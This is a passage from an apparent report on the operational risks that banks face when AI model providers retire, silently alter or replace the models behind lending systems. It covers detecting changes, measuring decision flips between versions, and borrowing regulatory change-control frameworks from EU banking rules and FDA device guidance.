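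Kim overstates the result by describing these late migrations as happening after the application had started to fail. When the two researchers read the genuine late changes in their sample, they classed 40% as repairs to a broken service and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Most of the rest were tidying. Some of these developers had probably stopped using the model before it shut down, or were not running the application at the time. If the 40% holds more widely, about a third of all migrations were emergency repairs, which is still a lot given that shutdown dates are published.

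Late migrations were less common when notice was longer. The late share was 89% for Anthropic, 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring its Assistants API, a service for building assistants, and only 13% of those migrations were late. Kim also fitted a statistical model to the odds of being late, which are the number of late migrations divided by the number on time. The odds fell by about 74% each time the notice period became 2.7 times longer. If 89% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, the odds are 89 to 11, or about 8.1. Tripling the notice to 180 days would cut the odds to about 1.8, so about 65% would be late.

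The relationship between notice and lateness is less consistent than the calculation suggests. Among retirements with roughly six months' notice, the unadjusted late share ranged from 59% to 97%. Across the 13 retirements that Kim compared, the correlation between notice and lateness was moderate and fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The Assistants API was the only large example with a firm year's notice. Leaving it meant rewriting code, not just changing a model name, and that alone may have made developers plan ahead. A bank should prefer longer notice, but the study does not show how much difference another three months would make.

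Banks can learn more from how the failures happened than from the percentages. In 94% of migrations, developers edited the program's source code, which suggests they had written the model's name directly into it. A quarter had to change the name in three or more files. Missing one would have left part of the application calling a model that no longer existed.

About 8% of genuine migrations involved a silent failure, in which the software caught the error and continued running. Some applications returned an empty result or an apology, and one that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A loan system could likewise return "decline" whenever the model gave no usable answer, if it had been programmed to do so. At 10,000 applications a month, the hypothetical bank would decline more than 300 businesses a day without assessing them, and its records would show a valid-looking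 recommendation for each. Returning "refer" would be safer, but the credit team would soon have more applications than it could review.

An abstraction layer is shared software between an application and its models that lets developers change models in one place. Many companies install one to become less dependent on a provider. In Kim's data, 70% of changes were late in projects that already had a layer, against 72% in projects without one. A layer can make a migration easier, but somebody still has to know that it is due. Kim says that a layer makes the change smaller, but the figures do not clearly support this. Projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines and those without one added 8, perhaps because the projects with a layer were more complicated to begin with.

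All this evidence comes from open-source projects, so the 82% is not an estimate of how often banks are late. Many of these projects are hobbies or experiments, and their owners lose little if the software stops working for a month. A bank would notice a broken loan system much sooner, and it has staff to read suppliers' notices. But it also has to validate and approve the replacement, so it could miss a deadline that a hobbyist would easily meet. Kim's search also missed developers who did not name the retired model when describing the change, and those who abandoned their projects.

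### Changes nobody announced

A provider's serving software groups customers' requests, runs the model on the provider's chips and picks each word from the resulting probabilities. A fault or an improvement at any of these steps can change the output even when the model's weights stay the same.

Compression, which engineers call quantisation, changes the model's weights themselves, because the provider stores each number less precisely. The rounding errors are tiny, but together they shift the probabilities of the words the model might choose. A clear application will probably get the same recommendation as before, but the model might now approve a borderline one in only seven runs out of ten, where it used to approve it in nine, even if its average accuracy barely changes.

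Resellers create another risk, because they can charge for one model and supply another. Bruckner (2026), whose work Kim summarises, identified models from their one-word answers to trivial questions. Some services sold under proprietary brands were statistically indistinguishable from models that anyone can download. This does not prove fraud, since a company may be entitled to sell an open model under its own brand. But a bank that pays for a particular model needs to know that it is getting that model. The risk is probably much smaller for a bank that buys from the model's maker or a large cloud host.

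### How fingerprinting works

Statistical fingerprinting tests whether a model's current answers come from the same distribution as answers the deployer stored earlier. The invented bank could run this test as follows (the numbers are made up).

1. The bank picks a short question with several reasonable answers, such as "Name a colour", and asks for one word.
2. When it validates the model, it asks the question 1,000 times in separate requests and stores the results. The model answers blue 62% of the time, green 21%, red 11% and something else 6%.
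3. Some weeks later, it asks another 1,000 times with the same wording and settings. Now it gets blue 51%, green 27%, red 14% and something else 8%.
4. It adds up the differences, 11 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 22, and halves the total, because every answer that blue lost went to another colour. The gap is 11 percentage points.
5. To see what chance alone would produce, it mixes all 2,000 answers together, splits them at random into two groups of 1,000 and measures the gap again. It repeats this several thousand times. The typical gap is about 3 points, and a gap of 11 almost never appears.

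The bank can conclude that something has changed. It could not have done so with only 100 answers in each batch, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of 8 or 9 points. If the bank runs the test every day and investigates any gap large enough that chance would produce it only 1% of the time, it will have three or four false alarms a year. Repeating the test with fresh answers before calling anyone would remove nearly all of them.

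This method is good at detecting a different model, and it may also detect a new hidden instruction or heavy compression. But a question about colours has little to do with lending. When OpenAI fixed how two of its models read images in September 2026, a fingerprint made of text questions would probably have missed the change, even though a bank's scanned accounts might have produced different figures. A model may also change its answer about colours and still make the same recommendation on every loan.

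A change that affects few requests is also hard to detect. If the provider sends 2% of requests to another model, the shares can move by at most 2 points, which is less than they usually move by chance in the example. A dishonest reseller might recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. If the reseller supplied a substitute from the first day, the bank's stored reference answers would come from the substitute and every later test would pass. The bank can avoid this last problem by collecting its reference answers directly from the model's maker.

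A bank that buys finished software may not know which model it uses. LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini and colleagues presented in 2025, can, according to Kim, identify the model from a handful of exchanges with the application, even when the application adds its own instructions and retrieved documents.

### An inventory and a calendar

The first control is a record of which decisions depend on which version. For the invented bank's loan system, the entry would contain:

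- the exact model name, the host and the region
- the versions of the prompt, settings and retrieval software that the bank validated with it
- every file in which the model's name appears
- the earliest possible retirement date, and where the bank found it
- the person who answers for the system, and a deputy

The bank should also store the model name with each recommendation. If the response includes the name of the model that produced it, the bank should store that name, because the name in the request could be wrong after Google's changes in October.

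Staff will forget to list some systems, so the bank needs to check the inventory against actual use. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by access key, which would reveal a team still calling an old version. OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the model information that software can request, so a short program could check every model in the inventory each morning. Kim also suggests comparing the model names in a program's code with the providers' retirement lists, and blocking new releases of the program as a deadline approaches.

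These automatic checks matter because email notices can be missed. Several developers in Kim's study learned of a retirement from an error message, and Kim notes that a notice doesn't reach the right people if it goes to a contractor who once created the account. Anthropic emails customers who use its own service but tells those on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves. In 2025, Microsoft sent its notices to everyone with certain roles on the account, from a mailbox that nobody monitored for replies. A shared address that several people at the bank read is safer than one person's inbox.

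Retirement dates can also change. In September 2026, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of an image model from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027, 18 days before it was due. A customer who posted *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* on Google's forum had found a date of 20 October 2026 for one of Google's platforms and none for the other. The calendar should therefore list a separate date for each host, and the bank should plan around the earliest.

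It should also start before the formal notice arrives. Tursio needed a couple of months to move its prompts the first time, which would have used up a 60-day notice and left no time for validation. Microsoft Tech Community advises customers to begin testing candidates as soon as a model enters the "legacy" stage, which precedes deprecation. It also recommends manual upgrades with explicit certification for high-risk or regulated uses. For the loan system, a sensible rule would be to begin four or five months before the earliest date the provider might retire the model.

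### Daily reference questions

Fingerprinting provides little information about lending, so the bank also needs to test the system on loan applications. It could set aside 100 past applications, run them through the whole system every morning and count how many recommendations match the ones the system usually gives.

Suppose that 60 of the files are clear and always get the same recommendation, while the other 40 are borderline and get their usual recommendation 85% of the time. On an average day, 94 files will match their usual recommendation. The count would fall below 87 by chance about once in two years, so an alarm below 87 is reasonable. If a change in the model reduced the match on borderline files to 60%, the average would drop to 84, and the bank would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change on the first day.

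The test would miss smaller changes. A change that altered 1% of recommendations would affect only about one of the test files. The bank could use more files, which would cost more, or add up the results over several weeks, which would take longer. It should periodically replace some of the files as its applicants change, but not all at once, or it will be unable to compare new results with earlier ones. An alarm may also be caused by a fault in the bank's own retrieval software, so engineers should check that before they complain to the provider.

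### Contract terms

Published policies are a weak basis for a lending system, because the provider can rewrite them. A bank with enough buying power should try to put the important points into its contract. The most valuable is a minimum notice period long enough for the bank to do its own validation, with notice sent to a named address at the bank. The bank should also ask the provider never to use a different model without the bank's consent, because it is better for the loan system to return an error than an unvalidated recommendation.

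The contract can also cover changes behind a fixed version. The bank could ask for notice when the provider compresses the model, replaces its serving software or edits its hidden instructions. Providers may resist, because they adjust their serving software often and most adjustments have no visible effect. They might more readily accept a narrower term, such as prompt notice of any fault known to have affected answer quality, with the dates and the share of requests involved. The bank could then find the applications it processed on those dates and run them again.

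The bank also needs to negotiate access. The replacement should be available in its own region before the old model is retired, with enough capacity to run both at once. The bank may also want to keep using the old model for a while after the public shutdown, to finish comparisons or answer a complaint. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for this purpose. AWS warns that some model makers will raise prices for models near retirement, so the contract should cap any increase.

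A small lender will probably have to accept the standard terms, but it can still choose a host that gives longer notice before retiring a model, and refuse to use preview models for decisions. Even a large bank is unlikely to remove a provider's right to withdraw a model quickly for safety or legal reasons, so it needs a fallback it has already validated.

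## How decisions change when the model changes

Suppose the invented bank tests a replacement on one month's 10,000 applications, and experienced lenders have agreed on the right recommendation for each. The old model gets 8,500 right and the new one 8,700, an improvement of two percentage points. The new model may have corrected 200 of the old model's mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 900 and made 700 new ones. In the second case, 700 businesses that the old model judged correctly would get a wrong recommendation.

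Each of those 700 is a negative flip, a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The usual formula for the negative flip rate is:

negative flip rate = (cases where the old model was right and the new one is wrong) ÷ (all cases)

In the example, the negative flip rate is 700 ÷ 10,000, or 7%. The change in the average score is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, here 9% − 7% = 2 percentage points, so the bank cannot work out either rate from that change alone. From the two models' average scores, it can tell only that there are between 0 and 1,300 negative flips, because each one is a mistake by the new model, which makes 1,300 mistakes in total.

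Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 700 ÷ 8,500, or 8.2%. The two rates are close when the old model was accurate, but on a hard task where it was right only 40% of the time, a rate of 7% by the first formula becomes 17.5% by the second.

### From image classifiers to language models

The term "negative flip", meaning a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, comes from research on image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the same classifier that differed only in the random values from which training began. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their outputs differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of images without changing overall accuracy. Even a switch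 from a much older network to a far more accurate one produced negative flips on 3% of images.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extends the measure to language models. It also counts cases where both models are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. For example, the old model might approve a loan application that should go to staff, and the new one might decline it. The ordinary formula doesn't count this change, even though it matters to the applicant.

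Both teams reduced negative flips by training the new model to stay closer to the old one. Yan and colleagues cut the rate from 6.4% to 2.4% in one test with almost no loss of accuracy, and Echterhoff and colleagues reported reductions of up to 40%. A bank that rents its model cannot retrain it this way. The model's provider could, but the provider does not know which of the bank's past recommendations were right.

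### Three GPT upgrades

The best measurements on commercial models come from *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026). In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 public test questions, 50 times each, changing only the model name in the request. Of these questions, 500 tested graduate-level knowledge, 100 were olympiad mathematics problems, and 300 tested whether a model follows exact instructions.

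A question counted as reliably better or worse only if its share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. A check that repeated this procedure with the answers shuffled at random between the two models 1,000 times found essentially no reliable changes.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
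|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

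All nine comparisons contain both gains and losses. In the six where the average rose, results on 4.4% to 8.3% of questions became reliably worse. But results on most questions, 54% to 80% depending on the comparison, were practically equivalent before and after.

The last column can include questions that the new model still usually gets right, so it is not quite a negative flip rate. A question that the old model answered correctly 45 times in 50 and the new model 30 times in 50 would count as reliably worse. The same drop in accuracy on a loan application would raise the chance of a wrong recommendation from 10% to 40%.

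In all three tests, moving directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol changed results on fewer questions than the two smaller upgrades combined. In mathematics, results changed on 23% of problems at the first upgrade and 24% at the second, but only 15% differed reliably between the first model and the last. The second upgrade must have undone some of the first one's changes. A bank that adopts every release may therefore put applicants through reversals that it would avoid by skipping one.

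The average score can also rise while accuracy in one subject falls. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the knowledge score rose 2.3 points, but accuracy on the 57 medical questions fell 3.2 points. Medical accuracy then rose 6.2 points with Sol. These questions are too few to support a general claim about medicine, but a lender could face the same problem with one kind of customer. If most of the invented bank's 700 negative flips involved farms, the fault would be more serious than if they were spread across all customers, even though the average would be the same.

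Part of the decline in instruction-following came from formatting. The test gives a strict score for the output as written and a loose score after removing some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. How much this affects a deployer depends on the software that reads the model's output. If the loan system's software rejects a recommendation because of an extra heading or symbol, the strict score is the relevant one. Software that tolerates such extras would avoid most of the loss without any change to the model.

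### What a single run misses

Checking for negative flips takes at least one run of each case through each model. Xu and Wu simulated this minimal check by drawing one stored answer per question from each model. Across the nine comparisons, the full data showed 202 reliable declines. The single answers went from right to wrong in 87 of these, did not change in 105, and appeared to improve in 10. There were 175 right-to-wrong flips among the single answers in all, so the other 88 were false alarms.

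Comparing one run of each model on a loan application can fail to show that the new model is less accurate. Suppose the old model correctly approves a business in nine runs out of ten and the new model in only six. A single comparison will show the new model doing worse 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), no change 58% of the time, and an improvement 6% of the time.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found much the same in smaller models that anyone can download. Cacioli put 2,000 exam questions to two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, ten times each. The two Llama versions reliably differed on 425 questions, and a separate single run with randomness turned off missed 179 of these (42%). It flagged 329 questions as changed, 83 of them (25%) wrongly. Cacioli's abstract gives the 25% as a share of the unchanged questions, but the single run wrongly flagged only about 5% of those.

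Cacioli's test for a reliable change was lenient, requiring a shift of only two answers in ten. On a question that a model gets right half the time, two batches of ten answers from the same model would differ by at least that much about half the time. The totals, 21% of questions changed for Llama and 28% for Qwen, are therefore probably too high. But the typical shift among the changed questions was five answers in ten for Llama and nine for Qwen, which chance would rarely produce. Xu and Wu reached a similar conclusion with a stricter test and five times as many runs.

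Of the two upgrades, Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. The individual questions that changed in one upgrade had almost no relationship to those that changed in the other. A bank should keep the list of applications that went wrong when it last replaced its model, but it has little reason to expect the next replacement to fail on the same ones.

### Predicting the flips

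If the bank could tell which decisions were likely to flip, it could send those applications to staff or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether this is possible for six updates of small open models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some of the warning signals they tested came from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others measured how differently the old and new versions rated the same text.

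Each signal's score was how often it ranked a random negative flip above a random case that both versions got right, so 0.5 is chance. On the main multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two versions added useful information more often. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

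These scores depend on knowing which cases the old model got right, because only those can flip. A bank processing new applications doesn't know this. When Sheng and Lu tested without this knowledge, the score for confidence on the multiple-choice test dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence probably also flags many cases that both models get wrong, and sending those back to the old model doesn't help.

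Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips, but it also loses any corrections the new model made in those cases. In one mathematics test, the best signal caught 40% of the flips without a clear net benefit. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a programming test. That is three of the test's 164 problems, and they picked the signal after seeing the results.

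The method is even less practical for a deployer that rents its model, because most of the signals require access to the model's internals or its probabilities, which providers often withhold. Until the provider retires the old model, the bank can at least run both models on the same application and see whether their decisions differ.

### Prompts fitted to the old model

Xu and Wu used short, plain prompts for most of their questions. The hypothetical bank tailored its prompt to the old model, so some apparent weaknesses in a replacement may come from a mismatch with that prompt.

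*Prompt Migration* describes what happened in 2025 when Tursio, a company whose software turns business questions into database queries, ran its old prompts on newer models. The prompts had passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, but passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models followed instructions more literally. When asked for a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 left out the instruction to sort the results, which the old model had added without being told to. Both newer models treated a column called TIMES_LATE, presumably a count of late payments, as a time. GPT-4.5-preview also added messages such as "could not find", which the software could not interpret.

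Rewriting the prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%, though some grew from a few lines to a page. Both perfect scores slightly overstate performance, because the company had adjusted the prompts until they passed those same tests. The bank's prompt could fail in a similar way. If it includes an instruction to consider "recent trading", the old model may have used the last twelve months, and nobody would have noticed that the prompt never specified a period.

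In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a new model can perform with its predecessor's prompt than with one tuned for it. On a standard programming test, GPT-4o scored 91.1% with its own prompt. The stronger model o3 scored 92.3% with the same prompt and 98.4% with a tuned one. On another programming test, o3 scored 77.9% with the old prompt, below GPT-4o's 79.8%, so a team that tried only that prompt could have rejected a better model.

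Rewriting the prompt is also risky. On that second test, one automatic prompt optimiser reduced o3's score from 77.9% to 63.8%. Wang and colleagues' own optimiser did better, but they were promoting it and tested it mostly on programming, so the size of its gains may not carry over to lending.

Other results on moving prompts between models are mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 49 cases in which a prompt tuned for one model was used on another. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on reading and inference. A prompt tuned for one model mostly left the others' performance unchanged or made it worse, with an average change of −1.4%. At Verint, an old prompt still worked well on a new model.

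The kind of instruction may explain some of the difference. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably, while rules about output format need adapting for each model. This suggests that the bank's lending policy should transfer to a new model better than its instructions for laying out the recommendation. But the bank can't assume that either will transfer, since Tursio had problems with both kinds of instruction.

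### Evidence from lending

Xu and Wu used medical exam questions, and Tursio's software makes no decisions about customers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), who work at a Spanish bank and a Spanish insurer, tested something closer to a lending decision in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rate the risk of an imaginary borrower with an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. Debt payments were 40% of income, so the correct rating under the rules in the prompt was medium risk.

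Researchers asked a model to rate a borrower's risk, wording the request in five ways and running each version 100 times at three levels of randomness. The share of correct ratings depended strongly on the wording, and the wrong answers rated the borrower as high risk. Asking the model to review the ratio before answering did not reliably help. With one wording, some answers began with "High risk", worked through the calculation and then changed the rating to medium. All the answers to that prompt were correct when judged by their final rating, but software that read only the first line would have recorded some of them as high risk.

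The experiment shows that a deployer could mistake the effect of new wording for the effect of a new model. If the bank rewrites its prompt while replacing the model, as Tursio did, it needs to test both prompts on both models to tell which change caused a different recommendation. The experiment involved only one model and one easy borrower, so it does not measure how much two models disagree about the same applicant.

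A swap could also change how the system treats different groups of applicants, and the overall approval rate might not show it. Suppose 2,000 of the invented bank's 10,000 applications come from businesses owned by recent immigrants, and the old model approves 60% of both these and the rest. The new model approves 54% of the first group and 61.5% of the second. That makes 1,080 and 4,920 approvals, the same total of 6,000, but there is now a gap of 7.5 percentage points between the groups. The bank would have to investigate the gap, though it would not prove discrimination, because the new model may be measuring real differences in the accounts more accurately.

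Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest testing this more directly by adding a demographic detail to an otherwise identical request, running it many times and comparing the answers. They tried this only with a request for the best music album, where telling the model that the user was older moved its choice from Pink Floyd towards the Beatles. The bank could run the same pairs of loan applications through both models and see whether the effect of the detail grows or shrinks. This would miss cases where the model infers the owner's background from a name or a postcode, so the bank would need to vary those too.

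### Reviewers who know the old model

The credit team decides referred applications using figures the model has extracted, and it knows where the old model tends to go wrong.

Suppose that in a typical month the old model makes 100 errors in the referred files. Eighty involve grants counted as income, which the reviewers expect and catch 90% of the time. The other 20 are in unfamiliar places, where the reviewers catch only 20%, so 24 errors get through in total. The replacement makes 70 errors, 10 involving grants and 60 involving leases. If the reviewers keep their old habits, they still catch 90% of the grant errors but only 20% of the lease errors, and 49 get through. The bank's decisions on these files then contain about twice as many errors as before, even though the model makes 30% fewer.

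*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of an update's compatibility with the user's earlier experience. It found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. It proposed retraining the model with an extra penalty for new errors, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), fitted the update to individual users and got a better trade-off on average, though the benefit varied widely between users.

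This research predates the large language models that banks now rent, and its remedies again require retraining. But a bank can tell its reviewers about the change. A list of twenty applications where the new model makes a mistake that the old one did not would probably be more useful than the new model's average score. Reviewers will also adapt through experience, but if the model is replaced after about a year, they may spend much of that time learning how it tends to err.

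Replacing the model can also change reviewers' workload. If the old model referred 10% of 10,000 monthly applications and the new one refers 14%, the credit team receives 400 more files a month. Hurried reviewers are likely to catch fewer errors, even those they know to look for.

### From test questions to loan applications

Xu and Wu suggest that organisations designing acceptance tests use the paper's figures as reference rates. The figures need a lot of adjustment first, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A question that every model always answers correctly cannot reveal a change, so they rejected several well-known tests. On one of them, only two of 30 sample questions varied enough to be useful.

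Most loan applications may be clear-cut. Suppose a hypothetical bank receives 10,000 applications a month, 2,000 of them borderline, and a model swap makes recommendations reliably worse for 6% of the borderline applications but does not change them for the clear ones. If the chance of a correct recommendation on those 120 applications falls by 40 percentage points on average, the bank makes about 48 additional wrong recommendations a month, before counting any improvements. Applying the 6% to all 10,000 applications would have given 240 additional wrong recommendations.

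Other differences could make a real swap worse than the tests suggest. Xu and Wu's short prompts contained no instructions written to correct one model's mistakes, so a new model had little to misread. The loan model also performs several tasks on each application, and a change in any of them can alter the recommendation. Finally, the tests weight all errors equally, while a bank may lose far more on one bad approval than it earns from several good ones. A replacement could therefore produce more positive flips than negative ones and still cost the bank money.

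The tests also have known correct answers, while the bank has to begin with its lenders' opinions. Where experienced lenders disagree about a file, the bank can tell that the new model's recommendation differs from the old one's, but it cannot yet count the difference as a negative flip.

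## How much revalidation a swap needs

A bank could revalidate a decision system in full after every swap, or do nothing when the provider describes an update as minor. SR 26-2's materiality and the OCC's tiers do not determine which is right, because they are based on a system's purpose and how much depends on it, and a swap usually changes neither.

### Full revalidation or none

The best argument for full revalidation is that nobody can predict what a swap will change. In Xu and Wu's tests of GPT models, every upgrade made results on some questions reliably worse. A fixed rule requiring full revalidation also stops a hurried team from arguing that its swap is too small to matter.

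A rule requiring full revalidation before every swap fails for lack of time. A bank with hundreds of applications on one retiring model would probably do a thin check on each and call it a full revalidation. Waiting for validation carries risks too. When OpenAI fixed how two of its models read images in September 2026, customers could not keep the old behaviour while they tested the new one. A bank required to validate first would have had to stop its system.

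A bank might trust its provider because the provider tests each update on a wider range of tasks than any one bank could, and because most updates are probably improvements. A bank that delays an update also keeps the faults that the update corrects. Trusting the provider is reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, recommends moving low-risk systems to each new default version as it appears, and important but less sensitive ones when their current version expires.

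But "minor" describes the release from the provider's side, and the provider has never seen the bank's applications. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower average score than GPT-5.5 on two of Xu and Wu's three tests, although its name suggests a minor update.

Improving one system can make another perform worse. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses the estimate to set the alarms on the ward. A routine update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system, which the hospital tested with the old estimates, may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. If the invented bank priced its loans from a risk grade in the model's output, a better grade could distort the prices in the same way.

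### The EU's rules for capital models

The most developed method for grading model changes comes from EU banking regulation. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own credit-risk models to calculate how much capital it must hold. The models rate borrowers, and the ratings are used to calculate the bank's risk-weighted exposure, its lending adjusted for risk. A lower figure means the bank needs less capital, so it has a motive to change its models to make its loans look safer. Since 2014, an EU regulation has set out which changes need approval.

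Under the European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014*, adopted in March 2026, a change to a rating system (a model plus the data and procedures around it) falls into one of three categories.

| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted exposure | Examples that count whatever the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval first | 1.5% or more for the whole group, or 15% or more for the loans the system rates | Switching from a simple linear model to a neural network; fundamentally changing how borrowers rank |
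| Give two months' notice | 5% or more for the loans the system rates | Adding or reweighting rating criteria; loosening a validation test |
| Report afterwards, at least yearly | Anything smaller | Tightening a validation test |

Suppose a group has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposure, and one rating system accounts for €10 billion of it. If a revised model cuts the €10 billion to €8.8 billion, exposure falls by 12% for the system and 1.2% for the group, so the bank gives two months' notice, during which the supervisor can reclassify the change as material. If the model cut it to €8.4 billion, the falls would be 16% and 1.6%, and the bank would need approval. The bank has to compare the two models on the same loans at the same date, so that growth in lending doesn't hide the effect. If an exact calculation isn't feasible, it can use a representative sample.

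Banks may not split a material change into smaller ones. Changes made to a rating system at the same time count as one, even if they differ in kind, and so do changes of the same kind made at different times. The EBA gives the example of a bank that changes how it accounts for money recovered from collateral, first for some types of collateral and then for others. As an exception, a bank may split a change that takes more than a year to introduce if it notifies the supervisor of a phased plan. When one change affects several rating systems, the bank assesses each system separately.

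Other provisions limit a bank's room to classify changes in its own favour. Someone independent must review the classification, and the bank must choose the highest category when in doubt. The reason for a change doesn't affect its classification, even if the supervisor demanded the change. By the same logic, a swap that the provider forces on a bank deserves as much scrutiny as one the bank chose.

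The EBA revised the rules because too many changes needed approval. Supervisors spent so much time on applications that they had little left to investigate their own concerns, and banks waited to correct known weaknesses. Banks told the EBA that approval had sometimes taken several years. The EBA cut the list of automatically material changes to fundamental ones, such as a redesign of the model, and moved most of the rest to prior notice unless they exceed the percentages. The European Central Bank is also simplifying its own approval process, according to an EBA press release (2026).

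The EBA also considered relying almost entirely on the percentages. It decided against this because about 70% of the changes classed as material over the previous three years would no longer have qualified.

The revision is now with the European Commission. The EBA's status page, *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions*, lists it as not yet applicable, so the 2014 rules still apply.

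This history is good evidence that when too many changes count as major, the repairs that validation is supposed to encourage are delayed. It probably overstates the delay a bank would face internally, since the bank's own validators don't have to wait for a supervisor. The EBA also expects credit models to change rarely, because credit risk usually changes slowly. A bank that borrowed this method for rented models would have to use it much more often.

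### Measuring the change in decisions

The hypothetical bank's loan recommendations don't directly affect its capital, so the bank needs another way to measure how much a model swap changes. The obvious measure is the share of decisions that change.

The EBA uses a similar measure for changes to the definition of default. A bank counts the borrowers who move into or out of default under the new definition, then divides that count by the number in default before the change. The bank sets its own threshold for this ratio.

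Counting changes in both directions is important because risk-weighted exposure is a net figure. A rise for one borrower can cancel a fall for another, and only an overall fall counts toward the percentages. Similarly, the approval rate can stay the same even when individual loan decisions change.

The choice of denominator matters most when one outcome is rare. Suppose a fraud system blocks 500 of 100,000 card payments. A new model also blocks 500, but only 250 of those were blocked before. It has changed 500 decisions, which is 0.5% of all payments but equals 100% of the original 500 blocks. For loans, the share of all applications works well enough because approvals and declines are both common.

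The bank also has to allow for randomness. In the earlier example, two runs of the same model differed on about 90 of 10,000 applications. If the old and new models differ on 300, the bank should compare that with 90, not zero.

An overall share can hide a large change for a small subset of applicants. The EU percentages partly deal with this because they cover both the whole group and the single rating system. The bank could likewise measure the share for the whole loan system and for each important type of applicant. If farms submitted 500 applications and received 100 of the 300 changed recommendations, the share would be 3% overall and 20% for farms.

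The bank has to test the replacement to find out how much testing it needs, but a quick screening run is enough for this. The bank puts a set of recent applications through both models, counts how often their recommendations differ and uses the result to decide which further checks to do. It doesn't need to know the correct recommendations at this stage.

For the same reason, the share altered doesn't measure whether the changes are good. It can also miss faults that ordinary applications don't reveal. The EBA kept some changes automatically classified as material because the effects of a new way of ranking borrowers may appear only at another stage of the business cycle. Similarly, a loan model that the bank screens in a good year might misread accounts from a recession. A low share is therefore a poor reason to approve a completely different model with little scrutiny.

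### Changes agreed in advance

Medical device regulators oversee AI software that its makers want to keep improving after approval. In the United States, a significant change normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But if a maker includes a predetermined change control plan in its application and the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

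A plan describes each intended change and how the maker will develop, test and release it, including the pass marks for the tests. It ends with an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. In a webinar on an earlier version of the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials recommended including only a few changes, each specific enough to test and all within the device's intended use.

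Their example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to work faster if its accuracy stays above set levels. The maker can therefore release a retrained version that is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug requires a new application, because the plan did not mention that change.

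The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has adopted the same structure. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) calls for quantitative, statistically sound pass marks and a mechanism that prevents the release of any change that misses them. The regulators acknowledge that plans take extra work to prepare and review, and that changing a plan usually requires fresh authorisation. Carvalho (2025) counts only 15 devices with such plans among the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had approved by the end of 2024, so there is little experience to show how well the plans work.

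### Modification under the EU AI Act

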